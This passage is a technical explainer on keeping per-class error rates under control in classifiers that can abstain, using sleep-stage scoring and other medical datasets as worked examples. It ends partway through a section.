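# Class-specific risk control for classifiers that can abstain

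## How a classifier abstains and how its errors are counted

Class-specific risk control keeps a classifier's error rate under a separate limit for each class. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed list of classes. The classifiers covered here can abstain, which means that when a case is too doubtful, they give it no single label and pass it on, usually to a person. Class-specific risk control takes most of its rules and vocabulary from the older and more common practice of setting one limit for all classes together.

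The running example is sleep staging. Electrodes record a sleeping patient's brain activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG), which an expert labels in 30-second pieces called epochs. There are five labels: wake (W), N1 (the drift from waking into sleep), N2, N3 (deep sleep) and REM (rapid eye movement sleep). Each epoch has exactly one correct label, so this is a multi-class problem.

A base classifier, now usually a neural network, learns from epochs labelled by experts. For a new epoch $x$, it outputs five scores, one per class, where $m_k(x)$ estimates the probability that $x$ belongs to class $k$. One epoch might score 0.05 for W, 0.48 for N1, 0.40 for N2, 0.02 for N3 and 0.05 for REM. Like probabilities, the scores are positive and sum to one, but training does not guarantee that a class with a score of 0.48 is correct 48% of the time.

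The network learns from the training set, the user chooses thresholds on the validation set, and the test set is used to measure how the finished system performs on cases used in neither step. A threshold chosen on the training data would look better than it is, because the network has already fitted those labels. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2021), who introduced one of the main class-specific methods in *SCRIB*, trained on 75% of ISRUC, a public collection of 89,283 epochs, and split the rest evenly between validation and test.

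### Chow's rule

Once a classifier can reject cases, it takes two numbers to describe it. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class with the highest score. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a label, and overall risk is the share of those labels that are wrong:

$$\phi = P(X \text{ accepted}), \qquad r = P(\hat{y}(X) \neq Y \mid X \text{ accepted}).$$

If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 epochs and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its overall risk is 5%. The 200 rejected epochs do not count toward the risk. A classifier that labels ten easy epochs correctly and rejects the other 990 has an overall risk of zero, so overall risk is hard to interpret without coverage.

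C. K. Chow gave the classical rule for rejection in 1970. The classifier outputs the most probable class if that class's probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects. Chow derived the threshold by assigning a loss to each kind of outcome. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $\varepsilon$. If the top class has probability $p$, outputting its label has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejection is better when $1-p > \varepsilon$.

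Often nobody can say what $\varepsilon$ should be, because that would mean deciding, for example, how many minutes of a technician's time equal one wrong sleep stage. The user can instead set a risk target, the highest error rate they will allow, and maximize coverage within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that this version of the problem has the same kind of solution, a cutoff on each case's probability of error.

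Suppose that, of 100 epochs, 60 have a top-class probability of 0.99, 30 have 0.92, and 10 have 0.60, and that the risk target is 5%. Labelling all 100 gives 7 expected errors, which exceeds the target. Rejecting an epoch from the last group removes 0.4 of an expected error, compared with 0.08 for one from the middle group. Rejecting the entire middle group would leave 4.6 expected errors among 70 epochs, or 6.6%, whereas rejecting about six epochs from the last group is enough to meet the target. If a rule rejects a safer case while keeping a riskier one, swapping the two lowers its risk at the same coverage, so the best rule always rejects the least certain cases first.

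The rule accepts some of the last group and rejects others, although their probabilities are equal. Franc and colleagues settle such ties by a random draw, but ties hardly occur when scores are finely graded. More importantly for what follows, the rule accepts the middle group even though it is wrong 8% of the time, which is above the target, because the 60 safe epochs pull the average down. Meeting a target for overall risk does not guarantee that any one case or class meets it, since low error on easy stages can offset high error on a hard one.

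All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. In practice their order matters more than their values, since a threshold only separates higher scores from lower ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between real abstaining classifiers and a perfect ordering into components. It finds that the usual repair, rescaling scores to match observed frequencies, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the ranking. Overstating scores for N2 alone is worse, because the network then ranks doubtful N2 labels above sound REM labels, and a single cutoff on the top score can no longer give the best coverage.

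### The SGR procedure

Chow's rule leaves open where to put the threshold when the true probabilities are unknown. A simple method is to try many thresholds on the validation set and keep the lowest one whose observed error meets the target. With only a few hundred cases, however, some thresholds will meet the target by chance even though their true error is higher, and the search tends to select them.

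In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated the method with 200 validation cases and a 5% target. It missed the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) had already offered a remedy, which later papers call Selective Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The user supplies a base classifier, one overall risk target $r^*$, a validation set of $m$ cases, and a small acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. The procedure then runs as follows.

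1. Sort the validation cases by their top score, from lowest to highest.
2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold, and accept every case that scores at least as high.
3. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the wrong labels among them, $e$.
4. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true risk at this threshold, by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$
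5. If $b$ is below $r^*$, there is room to accept more, so move to the middle of the lower-scoring half. If not, move to the middle of the higher-scoring half.
6. Repeat until the search has made $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ trials, then return the last threshold together with its bound.

The sum in step 4 is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer among $n$ cases if the true error rate were $b$. The bound is therefore the error rate at which a result this good would be very unlikely. For example, with 200 validation cases and $\delta = 0.1$, the search makes eight trials, so each gets a failure allowance of $0.1/8 = 0.0125$. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = 0.0125$, and $b$ drops below 5% only once $n$ reaches 86. On a validation set of this size, a 5% target therefore requires at least 86 accepted cases with no errors, or more if there are a few errors.

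Dividing $\delta$ by the number of trials accounts for reusing the same data. The bounds from all the trials then hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the user may keep whichever threshold the search ends on. The guarantee applies to the returned bound, not to the target. The published algorithm returns the last threshold it tried even if that trial failed, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from the target when the scores rank cases badly. Users should therefore compare the bound with the target before relying on the threshold.

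The procedure works well when the scores are good. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images each for choosing the threshold and testing, with $\delta = 0.001$. Without abstaining, the network was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1%, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

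In Zhou and Wang's simulations, where samples were small and scores were weak, classifiers using the same exact binomial bound never exceeded the 5% target, but only because they rejected nearly everything. Average coverage was 0.8% in the most favourable setting. Their version is stricter than SGR because it divides $\delta$ by the number of validation cases, so it needs 149 cases without an error where SGR needs 86. Even so, most of that strictness is due to the limited evidence that 200 cases provide. Hoeffding's inequality, a looser textbook bound, would have required 1,520.

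Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, apply SGR to the identification of molecules from mass spectra, arguing that a threshold that only matches the target on held-out data can miss it on new data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, describe a different search with the same kind of guarantee. It starts at the strictest threshold, works downwards, and stops at the first one that fails the test. Because the order is fixed in advance, every test can use the whole of $\delta$. Both searches test only the overall risk.

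### Counting by class

Two further quantities describe what happens to a single class $k$. The class-specific risk is the share of wrong labels among accepted cases that truly belong to $k$. The class rejection rate is the share of all cases of class $k$ that the system rejects:

$$r_k = P(\hat{y}(X) \neq k \mid Y = k,\ X \text{ accepted}), \qquad \rho_k = P(X \text{ rejected} \mid Y = k).$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 epochs are N1. The system rejects 70 of them, labels 30, and gets 12 of the 30 wrong. Of the other 900 epochs it rejects 90 and mislabels 18. The class rejection rate for N1 is 70% and its class-specific risk is 40%, while the overall risk is 30 errors in 840 labels, or 3.6%. The overall risk is an average of the class-specific risks:

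$$r = \sum_k \frac{\pi_k (1-\rho_k)}{\phi}\, r_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ among all cases. The factor $1-\rho_k$ is the one to watch, because the more of a class the system rejects, the less that class weighs in the average.

*How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* (2026) classifies sleep stages without EEG, using signals that a wearable device could record. When the classifier abstains on epochs whose top score is below 0.7, it keeps only 33.6% of N1 epochs, a class rejection rate of 66.4%. The paper considers this appropriate because these signals contain little information about N1, and it recommends that reports based on them omit N1 or merge it with N2.

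The effect can be beneficial for REM sleep. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), a study of patients with Parkinson's disease and a related sleep disorder, reports that a cutoff of 0.8 raises the share of correctly identified REM epochs from 85.3% to 95.6%, so class-specific risk falls from 14.7% to 4.4%. Recall, which also counts the REM epochs lost to the cutoff, falls as the cutoff rises, and 16 of 339 participants are left with less than five minutes of REM sleep.

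The same change can therefore count as an improvement or a loss, depending on the denominator. Two other error rates use different denominators. The class miss rate divides by all cases of a class, including rejected ones, and the predicted-class error divides by all accepted cases assigned a given label.

### Sets of labels

SGR either gives one label or gives nothing. A set classifier outputs every label that is still plausible. In the form that Lin and colleagues use, each class has its own threshold $t_k$, and the output is

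$$H(x) = \{k : m_k(x) \geq t_k\}.$$

Take the epoch from the beginning, with 0.48 for N1 and 0.40 for N2, and set every threshold to 0.35. The output is {N1, N2}. More than one label counts as a rejection, so the epoch goes to a technician, who also learns which two stages are in competition. If exactly one label passes its threshold, the system accepts the case. The class-specific risk keeps its meaning and becomes

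$$r_k(H) = P(k \notin H(X) \mid Y = k,\ |H(X)| = 1).$$

These thresholds can work in the opposite direction from Chow's. Raising the N2 threshold to 0.45 removes N2 from the set and leaves {N1}, so a rejected epoch becomes an accepted one. Raising both thresholds to 0.5 leaves the set empty. This is also a rejection, since an empty set gives no single label and the search code of Lin and colleagues counts it as uncertain. In *Learn then Test*, the empty set is the only way to abstain, whereas Lin and colleagues write a rejection by SGR as the set of all labels.

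The average number of labels per case and the share of cases with more than one label both measure how vague a set classifier is. In sleep staging, the second is closer to the technician's workload, since the technician has to look at an epoch whether two possible stages remain or four.

### Hard classes and rare classes

A hard class is one that the base classifier often confuses with others, while a rare class is one with few examples. The hardest class is not always the rarest, though people often conflate the two because a network may learn a class badly from few examples. In Sleep-EDF, another public collection, the data that Lin and colleagues kept out of training contain 57,424 wake epochs, 4,464 N1 epochs and only 1,946 N3 epochs. N1 is usually the hardest stage to classify, even though it is more than twice as common as N3 in these data.

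Experts also find N1 hard to label. *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* measured how well experts agreed when labelling recordings of 50 people, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.861 for REM and 0.742 for N3, but 0.406 for N1. A meta-analysis summarised in *Polysomnography in Transition* found lower values, and N1 was again the lowest, at 0.24 compared with 0.57 for N3. In the formulas above, the "true" class $Y$ is whatever label the experts settled on, so some of the measured risk for N1 comes from disagreement among experts, and no choice of threshold will remove it.

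A hard class has a high error rate, which the user can lower by rejecting more of its cases. For a rare class, the error rate is difficult to estimate. The chest X-ray data of Lin and colleagues include 34 COVID-19 images outside the training set, so an even split leaves about 17 for choosing a threshold, too few to tell whether the network performs well or poorly on such images.

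## Finding out whether one overall target is failing a class

A system can meet its target for overall risk while rejecting nearly every case of a hard class, or while accepting those cases and mislabeling most of them. Neither problem shows up in the overall risk, because it averages over the classes.

### How rejection hides a class's errors

Write $A$ for the event that the system accepts a case. Each accepted case truly belongs to exactly one class, so the overall risk splits into one term per class:

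$$r = P(\hat{y}(X) \neq Y \mid A) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k, \qquad w_k = P(Y = k \mid A).$$

The weight $w_k$ is the class's share of accepted cases. Bayes' rule turns it into the form given earlier:

$$w_k = \frac{P(A \mid Y = k)\,P(Y = k)}{P(A)} = \frac{(1-\rho_k)\,\pi_k}{\phi}.$$

If the system accepts $n$ cases, $n_k$ of them from class $k$, and gets $e_k$ of those wrong, then the class has weight $w_k = n_k/n$ and risk $r_k = e_k/n_k$, so it adds $w_k r_k = e_k/n$ to the overall risk. Because $r_k$ cannot exceed 1, a class cannot add more than its weight. If a class makes up 3% of accepted cases, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet an overall target of 5%.

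This example uses an invented validation set of 1,000 epochs, with N3 and REM left out for brevity. Each cell gives the number of accepted epochs and the number of wrong labels among them.

| | No rejection | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 600 / 15 | 585 / 10 | 540 / 5 |
| N2 | 300 / 32 | 260 / 18 | 180 / 6 |
| N1 | 100 / 54 | 30 / 19 | 5 / 4 |
| All | 1,000 / 101 | 875 / 47 | 725 / 15 |
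| Overall risk | 10.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% |

The overall results in the bottom row improve steadily, but those for N1 get worse. Its rejection rate rises from 0 to 70% to 95%, and its class-specific risk rises from 54% to 63% to 80%. N1 hardly affects the overall risk by the end because its share of accepted epochs has shrunk from 10% to 0.7%. It adds 5.4 percentage points to the overall risk without rejection, 2.2 points at a threshold of 0.7, and 0.6 points at 0.9.

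Moving the threshold to 0.7 rejects 70 N1 epochs, 35 of which the classifier had mislabeled. Removing them lowers the overall risk because their 50% error rate is far above the overall 10.1%. But it raises the risk for N1 because 50% is slightly below N1's own 54%.

To check how much of the improvement comes from the changed mix, one can hold the weights at their original 60%, 30% and 10%. The class-specific risks then average 9.4% at 0.7 and 9.6% at 0.9. So accepting fewer of the difficult epochs accounts for all but about half a point of the eight-point fall in overall risk. The 2.1% is still correct for the labels that the system gives out, but it is a poor measure of how well the system handles the three stages.

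The weights also make the overall risk specific to one population. Suppose another clinic's patients have twice as much N1, with the other stages reduced in proportion, and the epochs of each stage look the same. The class-specific risks at 0.7 do not change, but the overall risk rises from 5.4% to 7.8%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a related problem.

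In that paper, the language models used one threshold set to keep the average error below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, their error exceeded the limit for individual groups in 47% of resampled trials.

### Strict targets and loose targets

With a target of 2.5%, the user of the invented system would choose the threshold of 0.9. The system would then send 95 of the 100 N1 epochs to a technician and mislabel four of the five it kept. Anyone who counts rejections by stage can see this near-total rejection. It takes up the technician's time, but the technician can still label the epochs correctly.

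With a target of 11%, the same user would reject nothing, and the system would mislabel 54 N1 epochs that no technician would look at. This failure is harder to notice than near-total rejection, because the rejection rate is low and the overall risk is on target. To fix it, the user has to reject more N1 epochs, whereas a user who faces near-total rejection has to decide whether to accept more of them or leave them to the technician.

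A classifier cannot avoid rejecting some cases from a hard class. If it is right on a share $p$ of all cases and accepts a share $c$, its accuracy on accepted cases cannot exceed $p/c$, however well its scores rank them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this known limit as a check to run before comparing scores. In the example, the network gets 46 of 100 N1 epochs right, so a class-specific risk of 10% allows it to accept at most 51 epochs, 46 right and 5 wrong. Even with perfect scores, it would have to reject the other 49. The threshold of 0.7 accepts only 30 epochs, of which 11 are right, so 35 correct labels are rejected and 19 wrong ones are accepted. The trouble with N1 therefore comes from both the network's accuracy and the way its scores rank the epochs.

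The limit matters in practice for rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues gave language models the clinical findings of 2,000 patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Eight small models put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases where the disease affects fewer than one person in 100,000, compared with around 40% for less rare diseases. If such a model answered only one in ten of the ultra-rare cases, at most 46% of its answers could be right. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 18.6%, or 22.4% with its reasoning mode on, so the limit does not rule out 50% accuracy for it at that coverage. Each figure covers a prevalence band containing many diseases, so accuracy on a single disease could be higher or lower.

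### Four medical datasets under one target

Lin and colleagues measured what a single target does to individual classes, using SGR as a baseline for SCRIB, their own method with a separate threshold for each class. They used four datasets:

- **Sleep-EDF** contains 153 whole-night recordings with two EEG channels. The network learned from 122 of them.
- **ISRUC** contains recordings of 100 people, from which the network received six EEG channels.
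- **ECG** contains 8,528 recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The classes are normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms, and recordings too noisy to read.
- **X-ray** contains 5,508 chest images from 2,874 patients. The classes are COVID-19, other viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and normal.

They set the overall target at 10%, or 15% for ECG, where the network was weaker. For each class they computed the excess risk, $\max(0,\, r_k - r^*)$, which is how many percentage points the class's risk $r_k$ is above the target $r^*$. They averaged it over 20 random splits of the held-out data into validation and test halves. The rejection rates below come from the appendix of the 2021 preprint.

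| Dataset | Held-out cases by class | Target | Cases rejected | Average excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF | W 57,424; N1 4,464; N2 14,812; N3 1,946; REM 5,259 | 10% | 1% | 16.9 points |
| ISRUC | W 4,907; N1 2,857; N2 7,255; N3 4,476; REM 2,985 | 10% | 43% | 8.6 points |
| ECG | normal 2,893; other 1,579; atrial fibrillation 449; noisy 145 | 15% | 97% | 46.2 points |
| X-ray | COVID-19 34; other viral 547; bacterial 1,002; normal 400 | 10% | 56% | 5.7 points |

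SGR does not guarantee a risk limit for individual classes, so these excesses do not mean that it malfunctioned. They measure how much a user would underestimate the risk in these classes by treating the overall target as a limit for every class.

The target was loose for Sleep-EDF. Without any rejection, the network's overall risk was already close to 10%, largely because more than two thirds of the epochs are wake. SGR therefore needed to reject very little, and the network's errors on the harder stages stayed in the output. The excesses of the five stages add up to about 85 points. Lin and colleagues plot each stage's risk only for a stricter run with a 5% target. In that run, the overall risk was 4.5% on Sleep-EDF and 4.8% on ISRUC, but the risk for N1 remained very high on both.

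The 15% target was strict for the weak network used on ECG, and SGR rejected 97% of the cases. That left only about 75 accepted cases across four classes in a test half of about 2,500, so the class-specific risks are rough estimates. The excess over the target is still large, averaging 46 points across the four classes. A single class can exceed the target by at most 85 points, so at least three classes must have been over it in some of the splits.

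The random splits put data from the same patient in both halves, which usually makes results look better than they would on new patients. When Lin and colleagues kept each patient's data together, the average excess was similar, at 18.2 points on Sleep-EDF, 8.6 on ISRUC and 43.0 on ECG.

Lin and colleagues also argue that a single target leads to extreme rejection of hard classes such as N1, while the system always labels easy ones. They do not report rejection rates by class in either the preprint or the version published at AAAI in 2022, so their results do not test this claim. In a caption in the preprint, they state that SGR has to reject almost all examples of difficult classes, but the figure plots class-specific risk, which leaves out rejected cases. They dropped that statement from the published version.

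The overall rejection rates support some conclusions about individual classes. On Sleep-EDF, SGR rejected no more than about 28% of N1, even if the reported 1% was rounded from 1.5% and every rejected epoch was N1. On ECG, so few cases remained that SGR must also have rejected at least 93% of the normal recordings, so it rejected the easy class almost as heavily as the hard ones. For ISRUC and X-ray, the overall rates are compatible with anything from heavy rejection of the hard classes to none.

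### Rejection rates measured by class

Other research has examined which classes a threshold rejects. *SleepTransformer* (2021) describes a sleep-staging network that measures confidence by how unevenly its scores are spread over the five stages. On a version of Sleep-EDF, a confidence threshold of 0.5 kept roughly 90% of a night's epochs. Most of the rejected epochs were N1, and only a small portion of the N1 epochs were kept. The overall rejection rate of roughly 10% does not show that the rejections were concentrated in N1.

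One overall target can fail N1 because N1 epochs get low scores. In *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026), the average top score was 0.712 for N1 epochs and between 0.849 and 0.916 for the other four stages. *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?*, described earlier, also found the lowest average for N1, at 0.630, and the highest for wake, at 0.771. A stage's frequency alone does not explain its average score, since N2 was the most common stage in those data but had the second-lowest average, 0.643.

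In that study, a threshold of 0.7 kept about a third of N1 epochs, and agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.452 to 0.622. Judging by the paper's other figures, that level of agreement corresponds to keeping slightly under half of all epochs. N1 epochs were therefore kept at about two thirds of the average rate, a clear disadvantage but far from total exclusion.

When many classes are rare, a classifier can reject every example of some of them. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, trained a network to recognize 759 kinds of diatom, a type of microscopic algae. It was right on 95% of test images. With a threshold of 0.934, it accepted 66.2% of the test images but rejected every image of some species that each made up less than 0.3% of the training data.

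N'gadi and colleagues consider this desirable because a specialist then examines the species on which the network has the least experience. This is reasonable if the specialist has time to examine a third of all images. However, the usual measures can miss a species whose images are all rejected. The study reports a score of 99% on accepted images, averaged so that each species counts equally, which should protect rare species. But a species with no accepted images has no labels to score, so the average reflects its absence only if the user counts it as a failure. N'gadi and colleagues call for rejection rules that take account of the class.

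### When abstention widens the gap between groups

In the invented example, N1 became less accurate as the threshold rose. Whether this happens with real classifiers depends on how confidence relates to correctness within the class. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose datasets in which some attribute usually accompanies a label, so that a network learns to rely on that attribute. One task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, and a network can learn to look for the tube.

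Jones and colleagues trained standard networks and grouped patients by each combination of label and attribute. One group, for example, had an effusion but no tube or other device. The network matters most for these patients because they may not yet have a diagnosis. The researchers then raised a threshold on the top score and tracked each group's accuracy on accepted cases.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group (the one with the lowest accuracy before any rejection) gained less or lost accuracy. In MultiNLI, a dataset for classifying how two sentences relate logically, rejecting half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In CelebA, used here for recognizing hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as rejection increased. On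 the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

The explanation uses a quantity called the margin, which is the network's confidence if the label is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident correct label has a large positive margin and a confident error a large negative one. A threshold $\tau$ rejects every case whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $M$ is the margin of a random case from the group, the accuracy on accepted cases is

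$$\text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{P(M \geq \tau)}{P(M \geq \tau) + P(M \leq -\tau)}.$$

Raising the threshold removes cases from the middle of the distribution outwards, so its effect on accuracy depends on which tail is heavier. Jones and colleagues proved a result for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, as the bell curve does. For these, the network's accuracy on a group rises with the threshold if the network is right on at least half of the group before rejection, and falls otherwise.

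Suppose the margins of two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for the easy group and −0.1 for the hard group. Without rejection, the network is right on 84% of the easy group and 46% of the hard group. Among the cases it accepts, these figures are 96% and 42% at $\tau = 1$, and 99% and 38% at $\tau = 2$. N1's accuracy in the invented example also starts at 46% and falls for the same reason.

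A hard group can be disadvantaged even when its accuracy rises. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong labels but draws them at random without regard to group. In the invented example, at a threshold of 0.7, such a draw would accept 92% of all correct labels and 47% of all wrong ones. It would accept about 67 N1 epochs with a class-specific risk of 37%, whereas the actual threshold accepts 30 with a risk of 63%.

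On the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this random draw. Jones and colleagues also proved, again under a mild condition, that this happens at every threshold if the two groups' margin distributions have the same shape but the hard group's is shifted lower. A single threshold therefore tends to favour groups that the network already classifies well.

These groups are not always whole classes. Patients with an effusion but no device are part of the class "effusion", and a class-specific risk would average them with patients whose tubes make the diagnosis easy, so a user who checks only classes could miss the problem. But the mathematics does not depend on what defines a group, so it also applies to whole classes.

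Jones and colleagues found that the disparities largely disappeared when they trained the networks to do well on their worst group. Rejection then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires knowing each training case's group. This is often a problem, but when the groups are classes, the training labels provide that information. The method also requires retraining the base classifier.

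### Tests on recent models

Newer models have the same problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studies models trained on pictures and text together, including OpenAI's CLIP. It shows that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. Classes of differing difficulty will rarely meet that condition, because a useful score should be lower where the model is less reliable.

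The choice of score can change the size of the coverage gap. In a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, with models accepting 80% of cases, thresholding the difference between the two highest outputs produced gaps 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as thresholding the highest output alone. But using the highest output alone led to more errors overall, and on a second dataset it raised the error of the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Changing the score therefore does not reliably fix the problem, and each candidate score needs testing on the user's own data.

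A classifier can achieve a low error rate by answering only easy cases. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested several language models that inferred voters' demographic category from their names and could decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 50.5% of voters. When a conventional name-classification tool labelled only its most confident 50.5%, it was right on 94.1% of them, 4.8 percentage points better than Haiku. The paper attributes the language models' high accuracy largely to abstention. It also cautions that error rates at equal coverage are not fully comparable, because the two systems may label different kinds of people.

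*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) includes a test on predicting income. Rejecting uncertain cases improved overall performance but left a 0.4 gap in the false negative rate between white men and Black women. The false negative rate is the share of people in the positive class whom the classifier places in the negative class, so the gap is between two groups within a single class.

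A study of intensive care shows that rejecting uncertain cases can fail to remove errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to detect 25 conditions from patient records and chest X-rays. A patient can have several conditions, so each is a separate yes-or-no question. When the main model answered every case, its probability of ranking a patient with a given condition above one without it was 0.739. Averaged over a range of rejection thresholds, this probability fell to 0.705, although rejection should have raised it.

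Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to scores that are unreliable for patients who have the condition. The average gap between scores and outcomes was 2 points overall, but 49 points among those patients. The 49-point gap probably overstates the problem. Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities gives most patients with a rare condition a low score, and every low score looks like a mistake when only those patients are counted. The drop in ranking performance does not depend on this calculation, so it is the stronger reason to check each condition separately.

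### The table to compute

A user can check for both failures with the validation set and a few lines of code. For each threshold, the code counts the accepted cases of each true class and the wrong labels among them. The thresholds should include one that rejects nothing, the one that meets the overall target, and at least one stricter value. The results for the invented sleep data are below, with the counts behind each class-specific risk in brackets.

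| Class | Cases | Risk, no rejection | Rejected at 0.7 | Risk at 0.7 | Rejected at 0.9 | Risk at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 600 | 2.5% (15/600) | 2.5% | 1.7% (10/585) | 10% | 0.9% (5/540) |
| N2 | 300 | 10.7% (32/300) | 13.3% | 6.9% (18/260) | 40% | 3.3% (6/180) |
| N1 | 100 | 54% (54/100) | 70% | 63.3% (19/30) | 95% | 80% (4/5) |
| All | 1,000 | 10.1% (101/1,000) | 12.5% | 5.4% (47/875) | 27.5% | 2.1% (15/725) |

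A high risk with a low rejection rate, as for N1 in the first column of risks, indicates that the class is being mislabelled unnoticed. A rejection rate far above that of the other classes indicates that the threshold is removing the class from the output. N1 has both problems at 0.7, where the system rejects most of its epochs and mislabels most of the rest.

The change in risk along a row shows whether a stricter overall target would help that class. N2's risk falls as the threshold rises, so a stricter target would help, though the system would reject more epochs. N1's risk rises, so none of the stricter targets tried would bring it under control. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) makes a related comparison for language models. It measures the share of questions a model can answer in an African language while keeping its error rate no higher than the rate for English. The equivalent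 here is the share of N1 epochs the system can accept at N2's original risk of 10.7%, but none of the three thresholds brings N1's risk that low.

The counts in brackets show how precise each percentage is. With four errors in five labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from 28% to over 99%, so the rise from 63% to 80% could be chance. If a class has no accepted cases at a given threshold, its class-specific risk is undefined, and the table should show "none accepted" instead of 0%.

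## Choosing what to limit for each class, and at what level

Once the table shows that a single target is failing N1, the user has to decide what to limit instead. The user can set a separate limit for each class on any of four rates, which can differ widely on the same output. $A$ is again the event that the system accepts a case, and $H(X)$ is the set of labels it outputs.

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers for N1 |
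|---|---|---|
| Class-specific risk | $r_k = P(\hat{y}(X) \neq k \mid Y = k,\ A)$ | When the system labels a true N1 epoch, how often is the label wrong? |
| Class miss rate | $\alpha_k = P(k \notin H(X) \mid Y = k)$ | For what share of all true N1 epochs does the output leave out N1? |
| Predicted-class error | $q_k = P(Y \neq k \mid \hat{y}(X) = k,\ A)$ | When the system outputs N1, how often is the epoch something else? |
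| Class rejection rate | $\rho_k = P(\text{not } A \mid Y = k)$ | What share of true N1 epochs does the technician have to label? |

For a rule that either gives one label or rejects outright, the miss rate follows from two of the other rates. A rejection of this kind leaves out no class, so the system misses a case of class $k$ only by accepting it and giving it another label:

$$\alpha_k = P(A \mid Y = k)\, P(\hat{y}(X) \neq k \mid Y = k,\ A) = (1-\rho_k)\, r_k.$$

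A low miss rate can therefore come from accurate labels or simply from few labels. For the 100 N1 epochs in the invented validation set, it comes from few labels:

| N1 epochs | No rejection | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific risk | 54% | 63% | 80% |
| Class rejection rate | 0% | 70% | 95% |
| Class miss rate | 54% | 19% | 4% |

A user who limits N1's miss rate to 5% would approve the threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the system rejects 95 of every 100 N1 epochs and mislabels four of the five it accepts. If the technician labels the rejected epochs correctly, only those four end up with the wrong stage in the patient's record. But if the system was meant to save the technician from labelling N1, it has failed.

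The product formula does not hold for set classifiers. A set classifier that outputs {W, N2} for an N1 epoch both rejects the epoch and misses N1, so its miss rate can be higher than $(1-\rho_k)\,r_k$.

The predicted-class error groups accepted cases by the label they received. At a threshold of 0.7, the system labels 11 N1 epochs correctly and mislabels 28 wake and N2 epochs. If it gave four of those 28 the label N1, then 15 epochs would carry that label and four of them would be wrong, so the predicted-class error would be 4/15, or 27%. The class-specific risk is 19/30, or 63%, because the system mislabels 19 of the 30 N1 epochs it accepts.

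Limiting the predicted-class error for every label does not close this gap, as Rava and Gang (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*. Suppose that, of the 28 epochs, the system labelled the 10 wake epochs N2 and the 18 N2 epochs wake. Suppose it also labelled nine of the 19 mislabelled N1 epochs wake and the other ten N2. The predicted-class errors would then be 4.5% for wake, 7.6% for N2 and zero for N1, yet the class-specific risk for N1 would still be 63%. The N1 errors are hard to see because they are spread among hundreds of correct wake and N2 labels.

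The predicted-class error matters most to someone who acts on a label, such as a doctor who treats every patient the system labels as having atrial fibrillation. An expert can also easily check it in use by reviewing a sample of the cases with that label. However, it depends on how common each class is. In a clinic with twice as much N1, the 27% above would fall to 14% even if the system handled each stage in the same way. The other three rates would stay the same.

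### Why an error limit does not get a class answered

A system that rejects everything makes no errors, so it meets any limit on the first three quantities. Rava and Gang define the risk of a class with no accepted cases as zero, and their procedure rejects every case if no pair of thresholds passes its tests.

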